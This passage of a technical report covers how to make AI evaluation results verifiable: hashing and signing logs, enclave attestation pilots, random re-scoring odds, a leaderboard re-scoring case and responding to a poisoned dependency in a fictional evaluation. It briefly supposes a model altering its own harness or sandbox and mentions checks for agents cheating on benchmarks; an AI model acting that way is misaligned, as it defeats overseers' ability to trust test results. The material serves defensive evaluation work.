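| **Code** | Commit ID, and whether anyone had changed the files since that commit | Both |
| **Dependencies** | Lockfile with hashes, and the hash of deck-image | Package versions |
| **Test data** | Hash of cleanup-200 | Dataset name, location and item IDs |
| **Model** | Hash of the weights, or the provider's name and version for a hosted model | Model name |
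| **Settings** | Every setting, including changes made during the run | Settings and mid-run changes |
| **Scoring** | Scorer version, grading-prompt, and the grader's input and decision for each item | Scorer names and settings, with whatever explanation the scorer saved |
| **Results** | Raw transcript of every run, with counts of failed and skipped runs | Transcripts, errors, and counts of planned and completed items |

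An Inspect log identifies the team's own code well because the commit ID is a hash. But it identifies packages only by version and datasets only by name and location, which can stay the same when the contents change. Adding the lockfile and a hash of the data file solves most of this problem with almost no effort. The scoring row follows *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which recommends logging the grader's input, instructions and decision alongside the agent's answer.

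Hashes also help with material the team can't publish. Many safety tests contain dangerous questions, or lose their value once a model has trained on them. If the team publishes the hash of cleanup-200 now, it can show the file to a chosen reviewer later, and the reviewer can confirm that nobody has changed it since, although the hash doesn't prove that the run used that file.

For a hosted model, an outsider could also ask the provider to confirm that the requests took place, using the request IDs in the Inspect log. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the logs include these IDs for OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers, except in batch mode. If the provider also developed the model under test, its confirmation isn't independent.

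### Why the raw logs matter

A score depends on the rule used to grade the outputs, and readers can try a different rule only if they have those outputs. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) re-graded stored outputs from several benchmarks. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, changing only the definition of a pass lowered the pass rate from 34.2% to 13.3%.

A reanalysis of the published records of GAP, a safety test for agents that use tools, found that 20.6% of the responses GAP had certified as safe included forbidden tool calls, which nobody could have discovered from the score.

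The record should include failed, crashed and skipped runs, because leaving them out can change the score as much as altering them. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluation, and none reported the number of such runs beside the headline score. In 31 of the 51 cases they classified, the software dropped failures without showing how many.

The rollout card, a proposed format, combines the raw records with the scoring rules and a list of what each score excludes. Teams can also use it to declare anything they removed before publication and why, which suits safety tests with dangerous content.

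### Signing the record

The UK AI Security Institute warns Inspect users that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". Inspect keeps a history of score edits, with the author and reason for each, but stores it in the same file as the scores, so someone who can rewrite the scores can rewrite the history too.

The team can make later changes detectable by hashing the complete record, signing the hash, getting a timestamp from an outside service and entering the hash, signature and timestamp in a public append-only log. Sigstore, which many projects use to sign packages, offers such a log. The team should sign as soon as the run ends, before it knows which records an outsider will ask to examine.

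Agent developers have been slow to adopt tamper-evident records. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) checked the documentation of eleven tools for recording what agents do and found none that made tampering with stored records detectable. Seyedkazemi Ardebili built NovaFabric to fill this gap. It signs and timestamps a record of the whole run, and its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering tested.

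In testing, NovaFabric captured every expected model call, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that ten test scenarios should have produced. It is designed to let outsiders verify its records with standard tools, but nobody independent had yet tried. After a fix to its rules, it removed all 14 types of planted credentials from the records, which matters because raw logs often contain keys.

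A signature makes the signer answerable for a log's contents, but it can't correct a log that was false from the start, whether a poisoned harness wrote it or someone with the signing key made it up. The team could add a verdict from BenchShield, the tool built by Zheng and colleagues, but poisoned software could falsify that too.

### How hardware can prove which code ran

A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is a hardware-protected area of a computer that can prove which code it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software, from the operating system up to the application, before running it, and the chip then signs the hashes with that key.

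A hardware attestation is a signed report containing hashes of the software loaded in an enclave. An outsider checks that the signature traces back to the hardware manufacturer, then compares the hashes with those of the software they expected. The enclave also encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't read it.

The comparison is useful only if the outsider knows which software produces those hashes. If the build is reproducible, they can find out by rebuilding the software from public source code, or they can rely on someone who has done so.

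*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that a cloud company would need the chip manufacturer's help to defeat this protection. Enclaves are designed to work that way, but researchers have broken them without such help, for example by manipulating how the computer addresses its memory. Users therefore need to reject reports from hardware or software with known flaws.

### Attestable Audits

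Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a model inside an enclave when the auditor and the model's owner don't trust each other. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the owner can't train on them, and the owner wants to keep the weights secret. A test takes five steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
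2. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes of the image and the enclave's public key.
3. The auditor and the model's owner each check the report. The auditor then sends the test code and data, and the owner sends the model, all encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, and the test code produces a single overall result.
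5. The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the data. It publishes the result with a signed certificate, which goes into a public log.

The certificate links the result to one exact model and one exact version of the test. The accompanying text describes the result as part of the certificate, but in the published pseudocode the signed data contains only the hashes of the model and the test. Anyone who builds this system should sign the result too, or somebody could attach a different result to a genuine certificate.

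The design also deals with a company that passes a test with one model and then serves customers a different one. Customers can use the model through a second enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the certificate. The enclave signs each answer together with the customer's prompt and the test score.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (attempts to provoke toxic replies). The compressed model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly in the enclave and 52.6% on a similar machine without one. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics processor (GPU), so compression seems to have affected the score much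 more than the enclave did.

Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $5.80 in the enclave, 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on a processor without one. The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%. Most of the extra cost came from having to rent a larger machine.

The same work cost $0.12 on the GPU and about 48 times as much in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues report a ratio of 21.7, but by their own prices that is the ratio for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. They expect enclaves on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

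### Double Blind Evals

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported testing this idea on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran it in an enclave on Google's cloud, using an Nvidia H100 GPU that also has a protected mode. The team included people from Google, the privacy organisation OpenMined, the evaluation institute AVERI, the benchmark developer MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

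The evaluator supplies the prompts and any test code, while the model's owner supplies the weights and the code that runs the model. Each party first asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the test to check that their code works together. Both then upload their real material, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code.

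Some of that code may contain trade secrets. In the proposed design, a party can hide parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The other party then knows, without reading the hidden code, that the code can't leak the other party's material.

The pilot used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from a reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute supplied a separate private set designed to draw out content harmful in the Singaporean context.

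| | Attestable Audits | Double Blind Evals |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator supplies** | Test code and data | Prompts and any test code |
| **Model's owner supplies** | Model | Weights and the code that runs the model |
| **What is measured** | Software image, model, test code and data | Software running in the enclave |
| **What the certificate contains** | Hashes of all these, linked to the result | Hash of the enclave's software |
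| **Model tested** | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| **Tests** | MMLU, XSum and ToxicChat | Private AILuminate prompts and a private Singaporean set |
| **Overhead** | 2.2 times the cost of the same kind of processor without an enclave | Under 5%, a figure quoted from Nvidia |
| **Scores published** | Yes | No |

Trask and colleagues did not measure the 5% themselves, so their pilot doesn't establish what such a test costs. They found legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

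AVERI staff decrypted the model's answers and scored them. The enclave therefore protected the prompts and the generation of the answers, but an outsider would have to trust AVERI for the scoring. This division of work is reasonable because AVERI had no stake in the model, though a poisoned package on AVERI's machines could still have falsified the scores.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. Gemini relies on some proprietary code that they could not replace with open-source parts, so AVERI agreed to run code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report. An evaluator who worries that Google might cheat therefore gets less protection from this set-up than the general design is meant to provide.

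### A poisoned package gets a valid certificate too

Attestation proves which code ran, but that code may still be malicious. Suppose a malicious release of plaintable had been in the Lighthouse environment when the team built its enclave image. The enclave would hash the image with plaintable inside, both parties would approve the hash, and the chip would sign it. Plaintable could then change the score, and the false score would come with a valid certificate. TanStack's users had the same problem, because its malicious packages came with accurate build records.

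The sandbox in Attestable Audits stops the test code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. But the test code still produces the result, so a package that it loads can change the result before the enclave signs it.

The hardware also may not detect changes made after the software loads. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its harness or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But they describe the enclave as hashing software as it loads, so catching later changes would require continued measurement during the run.

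Attestation still makes a poisoned package easier to deal with. Nobody can swap the software after the parties have approved it, so reviewers know they are reading the code that ran. If a dependency later turns out to be malicious, outsiders who have the full package list for each image can use the hashes to identify which published results used it, without relying on the evaluator's memory.

An enclave is most useful when it contains as little software as possible. A reviewer can read all of a short scoring script with two dependencies, but few will read an evaluation environment with several hundred packages. Lighthouse would be difficult to move into an enclave because its agent needs a container and a tool server, whereas both pilots used plain prompts and answers.

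### Re-scoring a random sample

Independent re-scoring requires no special hardware. Someone else scores the stored transcripts with separately built software and compares the verdicts with the published ones.

If scoring is quick, the outsider should re-score everything. If each transcript takes an expert an hour, they may only have time to re-score a random sample, but the chance of catching tampering that way is easy to calculate.

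Suppose an attacker altered k of the n records and the outsider re-scores m of them, chosen at random. There are C(n, m) possible samples, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Of these samples, C(n−k, m) contain no altered record. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

**1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m)**

Suppose 25 of a test's 500 records were altered, enough to move the score by five percentage points. If an outsider re-scores 60 records chosen at random, each altered record has an 88% chance of being left out of the sample, but the chance that all 25 are left out is only about 4%. The outsider therefore has about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

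If the attacker alters only five records, moving the score by one point, the chance falls to 47%. The table lists the chances for other sample sizes.

| Records re-scored, out of 500 | 25 altered (5 points) | 5 altered (1 point) | 1 altered (0.2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | 80% | 27% | 6% |
| **60** | 96% | 47% | 12% |
| **120** | 99.9% | 75% | 24% |
| **225** | Over 99.9% | 95% | 45% |

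Re-scoring a sample of 60 records usually catches large changes, but to have a 95% chance of catching a one-point change, a checker must re-score nearly half the records. The larger check is worthwhile mainly when the published score is close to a threshold for dangerous abilities.

The outsider can make detection more likely by drawing only from the results an attacker would want to fake, which in a test for dangerous abilities are usually the failures. If 400 of the 500 records are failures, drawing all 60 from those raises the chance of catching at least one of five altered records from 47% to 56%.

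The outsider should also wait until the team has published hashes of all the records before choosing the sample. Otherwise the team could correct the chosen records before handing them over. A single unexplained mismatch is reason enough to re-score the rest.

### A re-scoring that changed a leaderboard

Re-scoring has already exposed serious, though accidental, errors. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes results and full records for many agents. One of its benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, tests whether an agent can change flight reservations for a simulated customer. On the 41 tasks that involved the reservations database, HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent built for the benchmark.

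Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-scored the stored records without running any agent. The benchmark's scorer runs only when a conversation formally ends, and the general agent often stopped in a way that didn't count as an ending. The scorer had therefore graded only 51% of that agent's conversations, and HAL had stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest under the benchmark's rules, the general agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap disappeared.

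Liu suggests publishing the share of runs that the scorer graded beside every score, which would have revealed this problem at once.

Liu reported this and two other errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three on their own copy of the records and had added warnings to the site by early October. The published numbers did not change, so anyone who had already copied a score into a paper would not see the correction.

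### What the calculation assumes

The percentages in the table depend on three assumptions, and re-scorers can't take any of them for granted.

Re-scoring assumes that the stored transcripts are genuine. If poisoned code wrote a false transcript and a matching score, re-scoring would produce the same score. Comparing the transcripts with request IDs from a separate proxy gives some protection. Missing material can also hide cheating. The scoring method in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) includes a check for cheating, which flagged 10 of the 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had judged to be cheating. It missed the other run because a crucial script was never recorded.

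Evaluation records can mislead even when no one has falsified them. Liu found that 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records attributed the scorer's actions to the agent. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct solution.

**The second scorer should not share any poisoned component with the original.** Like a separate scoring machine, it should use different packages or a short script, and take no code or model settings from the log. If the test uses a model as judge, the scorer also needs a clean route to that model, because a poisoned gateway could change both sets of verdicts.

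Liu tested whether untampered scorers agree with each other by replaying the agents' own actions through the benchmark's scorer. The replay matched the recorded result for 97% of the specialised agent's graded conversations, but only 84% of the general agent's. At those rates, a sample of 60 would contain about two and ten mismatches respectively without any tampering. If an attacker had altered 25 of the 500 records, the sample would contain only about three of them, which would be hard to pick out among the general agent's ordinary mismatches.

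Model judges add further variation. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, the median difference was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the same judge scored a record twice, and 0.08 when a different judge gave the second score. Anyone re-scoring results therefore has to allow for small differences, and an attacker could hide small changes within that allowance. Scoring some trusted records twice beforehand shows how much disagreement to expect, and a person should review any larger difference.

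The second scorer can also be wrong. In τ²-bench, a related benchmark, the command for re-grading old records misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. Liu's first method of telling graded conversations from ungraded ones missed 73 cases, which he later corrected. When two scorers disagree, at least one is wrong, but finding out which takes further work.

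### Why not run the whole test again?

A full rerun on clean software produces new transcripts as well as new scores, which seems more thorough, but the scores may change because models don't behave identically each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models to always choose their most likely output did not remove the variation.

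A rerun could therefore miss the five-point change in the earlier example, and it has almost no chance of confirming a one-point change. More reruns give a better estimate of the model's average score, but they can't remove the chance error in the published score, which came from a single run and may be a point or two above or below that average.

Comparing the old and new transcripts line by line doesn't work either. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. Re-scoring avoids the problem because both scorers judge the same answers. It also uses far fewer tokens than rerunning the 500 tasks, which took about 213 million tokens per run on average.

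A rerun can reveal problems that re-scoring can't, such as false transcripts or a gateway that sent the questions to a different model, if they change the score substantially. Outsiders with a limited budget should re-score first. They can then rerun a few dozen tasks whose results matter most, several times each, to see whether the published outcomes are plausible.

### What evaluators publish today

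Some public leaderboards already release enough data for others to re-score their results. HAL publishes 380 archives of agent records, with a script to decrypt them. τ²-bench publishes many of its transcripts, and when a change to its scorer affected its banking tasks, it released every submission's score from before and after the change. Liu could not have found any of the errors without these records. The audit by Masters and colleagues found that most evaluation software makes re-scoring harder than necessary.

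A "verified" label on a score usually means less than it seems to. For example, EvalEval, a project that collects evaluation results, adds a checkmark to results submitted through an organisation's official Hugging Face account. EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark* describes the checkmark as a signal that the numbers come straight from the source. The checkmark confirms who submitted the score, but not that the test ran correctly.

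More usefully, Hugging Face's own Community Evals lets other people repeat a test. EvalEval explains that adding a benchmark requires publishing a file in Inspect's format that describes how to run it. An older Hugging Face service ran evaluations itself and marked its results with a token, as lewtun describes in *Add verifyToken field to evaluation results*. Readers still had to trust Hugging Face's software, but the score did not come from the model's developer.

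Hardware attestation is much further from routine use. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for hosted models, offers attested model runs through its interface, although both companies rent out enclaves. Most outside evaluators of a hosted model could therefore attest their own harness but not the model that answered. Google's part in the double-blind pilot shows that a large laboratory can arrange such a test, but the scores are unpublished, so outsiders have no result to check.

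Laboratories and evaluators could publish more without waiting for better hardware. A hash of the test data, a lockfile, the number of failed runs and a signed hash of the raw logs would fit on one page of a safety report and reveal no dangerous content. If the logs must stay private, the laboratory can let an independent evaluator choose a random sample, re-score it and publish the number of mismatches.

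## Responding when a dependency turns out to be poisoned

A team that has kept lockfiles, run records and protected logs will need them on the day it learns that it installed a malicious package. It should then work in this order:

1. Find every machine that installed the malicious version.
2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Isolate the affected machines.
4. Replace the credentials those machines could reach.
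5. Rebuild the machines from clean sources.
6. Decide which agent actions and evaluation results still stand.

The first five steps apply to any software. The sixth takes more judgement, and it depends on evidence that a hasty clean-up can destroy.

### A release installed at 20:50

Suppose the Lighthouse team tests an agent built on Microsoft's agent-framework. Every night, a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud installs the newest packages, runs the 200 tasks and scores them. The setup has no lockfile and no release-age delay. On 17 November 2026, the machine installs agent-framework at 20:50 UTC, 15 minutes after the first malicious release appeared, and gets version 1.26.1. The run ends at 23:40. This is the first test of a new model, and the company will decide on 20 November whether to deploy it.

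Read published a warning about the package at 22:03 UTC, while the fictional run was still going. The team saw the warning at 09:00 the next morning.

### Finding and isolating the machines

The team searches its inventories and build records for both malicious versions. It also has to search container images, package caches and any private mirror, because these may still hold copies that PyPI has removed. Read warns that a search for the file names in version 1.26.1 will miss version 1.26.2.

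The malware ran whenever Python started, and many tools for listing packages are written in Python, so running one could trigger it. The team should therefore copy the machine's disk and examine the copy from another computer. KBY Technologies reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, likewise recommends removal tools that don't run Python's startup files, which rules out pip.

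Besides the disk, the team should save the evaluation logs, the model proxy's records, Azure's sign-in records and any record of outbound connections. It should keep the copies in storage that no one can change with the infected machine's credentials. Cloud services often delete such records after a fixed period, so the team should export them before it starts a long investigation.

The team isolates the machine by blocking its network access from outside, and leaves it running because shutting it down would erase its memory. If data may still be leaving, the team blocks the network first. The team also has to cancel the next nightly run, which would otherwise build another machine the same way at 20:50.

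### Replacing every credential in reach

The stealer also searched other running programs, so the team must also replace the credentials of unrelated programs on the same machine. Some of the stolen data may never have reached the attacker, but the team cannot tell whether its own did and has to assume it did.

An organization that installed a poisoned dependency should create new credentials on a clean machine and revoke the old ones, because issuing a new key often leaves the old one working.

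Azure can give a machine its own identity, which lets any program on the machine request temporary access tokens, and the malware tried to do so. This identity has no password to change, so the team should remove its permissions until it has rebuilt the machine, then search Azure's records for anything the identity did after 20:50.

In May, Guardrails AI gave its users similar instructions, which OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) reproduces. Users who had installed version 0.10.1 were told to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential accessible from it, including GitHub tokens, cloud keys and registry tokens. They were also told to check their GitHub accounts for workflows or repositories they had not created, a sensible precaution against a worm that spreads through stolen accounts.

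Guardrails AI told users to go back to version 0.10.0 and to install it from GitHub while PyPI's quarantine lasted. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* later also listed a newer version, 0.10.2, as clean. At 2 pm Pacific time on 13 May, 44 hours after the malicious upload, Guardrails AI cancelled all API keys for two of its own services, Guardrails Hub and Snowglobe. This protected customers who never read the warning, but it interrupted service for those who had not replaced their keys in time.

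The public database entry appeared only on 19 May, six days after that deadline. A team that relies only on database alerts can lose a week, so it should also follow the security notices of the few projects it depends on most.

### Grafana's missed credential

After the TanStack attack, Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, believed it had replaced every exposed credential, but it had missed one.

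Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack* reports that Grafana Labs' build system automatically pulled in a poisoned package. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malware first ran at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first malicious TanStack packages appeared. The company detected the activity that day and began replacing credentials.

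Exactly 60 hours after the malware first ran, an attacker used an automated Grafana account to make a malicious change to the company's code. About six hours later, the attacker began copying the company's repositories. Grafana's security team learned of the attack on the morning of 16 May from a ransom demand, which the company refused to pay.

In an update on 19 May, Grafana Labs (2026) traced the mistake to a GitHub workflow it had at first judged unaffected. The evidence available on 11 May had suggested that the attackers held fewer credentials than they did. Listing every credential the build machines could reach would have taken more work but might have included the one that was missed.

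The second response was much broader. Within four hours of confirming the break-in, Grafana had suspended all its GitHub applications, whether or not it had evidence that they were compromised. It replaced or suspended the last potentially exposed credential late on 17 May, then froze all non-critical code changes for just over eight days. Staff audited 280 GitHub applications and scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering. Work on a repository could resume only after a full review and a move to short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials.

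Grafana Labs says the attacker downloaded its code without altering it. That is hard to accept literally, because the company's own timeline includes the malicious change on 14 May and the reversal of others on 17 May. The security company Mandiant reported more narrowly that it found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public code or in the production code delivered to users. That is reassuring for customers, but would be less so for an evaluation team, whose test code usually sits in a private repository.

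### Rebuilding

The Lighthouse team should build a new machine from a clean image made before 17 November, because deleting the malicious files wouldn't show what else had changed on the old one. The team should then install agent-framework 1.26.0 from a lockfile that also pins the versions of related packages, since the suspected account could publish several of those too. It should add the new credentials last.

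### Keep, re-score or rerun

For each evaluation result, the team needs to know when the package was present, what it could write to and whether untouched logs exist. The answers lead to one of three outcomes. If a result fits more than one row of the table, the lower row applies.

| Outcome | When the package was present | What it could write to | Untouched logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | At no time while the team produced the result | Neither the transcripts nor the scores, then or later | Complete transcripts and scores |
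| **Re-score** | During scoring or afterwards | The scores, but not the transcripts | Complete transcripts |
| **Rerun** | During the run, or at a time the team cannot establish | The tasks, the model's messages, the tools' output or the only transcripts | None, or incomplete |

A log counts as untouched only if neither the package nor a thief with the stolen credentials could have changed it. For example, it might be in immutable storage or match a hash that the team signed before the malware arrived. Because a thief can still use stolen credentials after the team removes the package, the risk lasts until the last one stops working. At Grafana, the most serious damage came days after the malware had run.

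Four Lighthouse results need a decision:

| Result | What the team finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **16 November, current model** | The run ended at 01:30 on 17 November, and its log went straight into protected storage | Keep |
| **10 November, current model** | The transcripts are in protected storage, but a colleague re-graded them on the infected machine at 22:30 on 17 November | Re-score |
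| **17 November, new model** | The package was in the harness from start to finish | Rerun |
| **October, older model** | The only log is in a folder that the infected machine could change, and nobody signed a hash of it | Rerun |

The October result would have been marked "keep" instead of "rerun" if there had been a signed hash that still matched. Making the hash at the time would have taken seconds.

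The new model's result is very probably correct, since the published analyses describe a credential stealer that received no instructions and mention no interference with scores. It is also the result the company needs, so a colleague might reasonably object to throwing it away.

For a routine development run, that would be a good reason to keep it with a note. A deployment decision calls for more, because the team would be asking other people to accept a score from a machine it has declared compromised. The rule deliberately leaves out the attacker's apparent motive, because early analyses can be incomplete and a team under pressure to deploy is badly placed to judge how harmless the malware was.

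The team can find out the new model's score only by rerunning the evaluation. Lighthouse's score depends on which files remained in the container, and only the infected harness recorded that. The model proxy may hold its own copy of the messages, which would show what the model really wrote, but that isn't enough to re-score the original run.

The team can rebuild the machine on 18 November, repeat the test overnight and have a result on the 19th. It should decide beforehand that the new score replaces the old one, whichever is better. Scores vary even between uncompromised runs, so a team that waits to see both could choose the one it prefers. If the rerun is late, the company should postpone the decision. The result from 16 November is sound, but it can't be used instead because it is for a different model.

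Theft can also make a test less useful in future, even if it leaves past scores unchanged. According to Read, the stealer collected some files in JSON, a common dataset format, from two folders that programs in containers often use. If the 200 tasks were in one of those folders, the stealer may have taken them along with the credentials. A developer could then train a model on them, so the team should plan to replace at least part of the set.

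### Reviewing what the agents did

An agent may already have changed code, sent messages or deleted files elsewhere, and running it again will not undo any of that.

The team should list every action the agent's accounts took from 20:50 until it revoked the last credential. It has to get this list from the services where the actions took place, such as GitHub or an email provider, because a thief using a stolen key from another computer would leave nothing in the agent's log. The team should first investigate any action that appears in a service's records but not in the agent's log.

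Matching records don't prove that an action was legitimate, because a poisoned package could have changed the agent's instructions, and the agent would then have logged the action as normal. If an action has lasting effects, a person should check that someone wanted it. If it is easy to reverse, it is simpler to undo it first and check afterward. Grafana reverted all code changes made by the automated accounts it had linked to the attacker, and finished within a day of confirming the break-in.

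### Who needs to know

A team that discovers a malicious release should report it to the registry before investigating further. PyPI lets users report a project as malware, and these reports sped up its response to the LiteLLM compromise. It gives extra weight to trusted reporters, whose reports on telnyx triggered an automatic quarantine. PyPI has already removed both releases by the time the Lighthouse team reads the warning.

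If the agent held users' credentials or acted for them, the team should quickly tell them which period is in question, which actions the team cannot vouch for and which keys to replace. The team can send this notice before it knows the cause.

Readers of the evaluation are easier to overlook because the attacker stole nothing from them. The team should mark the affected scores as under review where it published them, and write directly to anyone known to have relied on them. A later correction should name the package and version, and give the old score, the new score and the outcome under the rule. The correction is worth publishing even if the score stays the same, since readers who hear about the attack will wonder whether anyone checked.

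Grafana Labs also notified federal law enforcement. Separate duties may apply if the thief took personal data.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The first reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026. Three days later, Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the reporting website was live. Most of the Act's other requirements take effect in December 2027.

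The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page places the reporting duty on manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds open-source stewards, to the extent that they take part in developing such products. Stewards are organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that "all entities" must now report, which is too broad.

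Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and weaknesses in their products that attackers are exploiting. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) explain in *Get Ready* that an incident counts as severe if, for example, it leads to malicious code being introduced or run. The duty covers products released before September and can extend to cloud services that a product needs to work.

The Lighthouse team would have no duty to report just because its internal test installed a bad package. If the company sells the agent in the EU and the malicious release got into the product, it probably would. Counting from 09:00 on 18 November, when the team learned of the problem, the deadlines would be:

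| Report | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|
| **Early warning**, within 24 hours | 09:00 on 19 November |
| **Fuller notification**, within 72 hours | 09:00 on 21 November |
| **Final report on a severe incident**, within a month of the fuller notification | 21 December at the latest |

The early warning would therefore be due before anyone had carefully reviewed the rerun. The company would also have to tell affected users how they can protect themselves, though Werry and colleagues find no strict deadline for this. If the company is slow, the national response team that receives its report can tell users itself.

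From December 2027, manufacturers who find a vulnerability in somebody else's component must also tell its maintainer. Anyone not bound by these duties can report voluntarily through the same website, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

### Is there a duty to correct the score?

The Cyber Resilience Act covers product security, so a company could meet every deadline above and still leave a doubtful safety score on its website.

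The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, comes closer. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. A company would probably need to update its report if its case rested mainly on the 17 November run, but might not if several independent tests supported it.

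California's SB 53, also from 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks. A company that kept citing a score it knew to be unreliable could break that rule if the score concerned such a risk. The rule probably would not cover scores on Lighthouse, which tests whether an agent deletes the wrong files.

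Both texts are general, and neither sets out a procedure for an evaluation that ran on compromised software. A laboratory's own safety framework can fill this gap by requiring that, before anyone relies on the result, someone who is not responsible for the launch date decide in writing whether to keep it, re-score it or rerun the evaluation.
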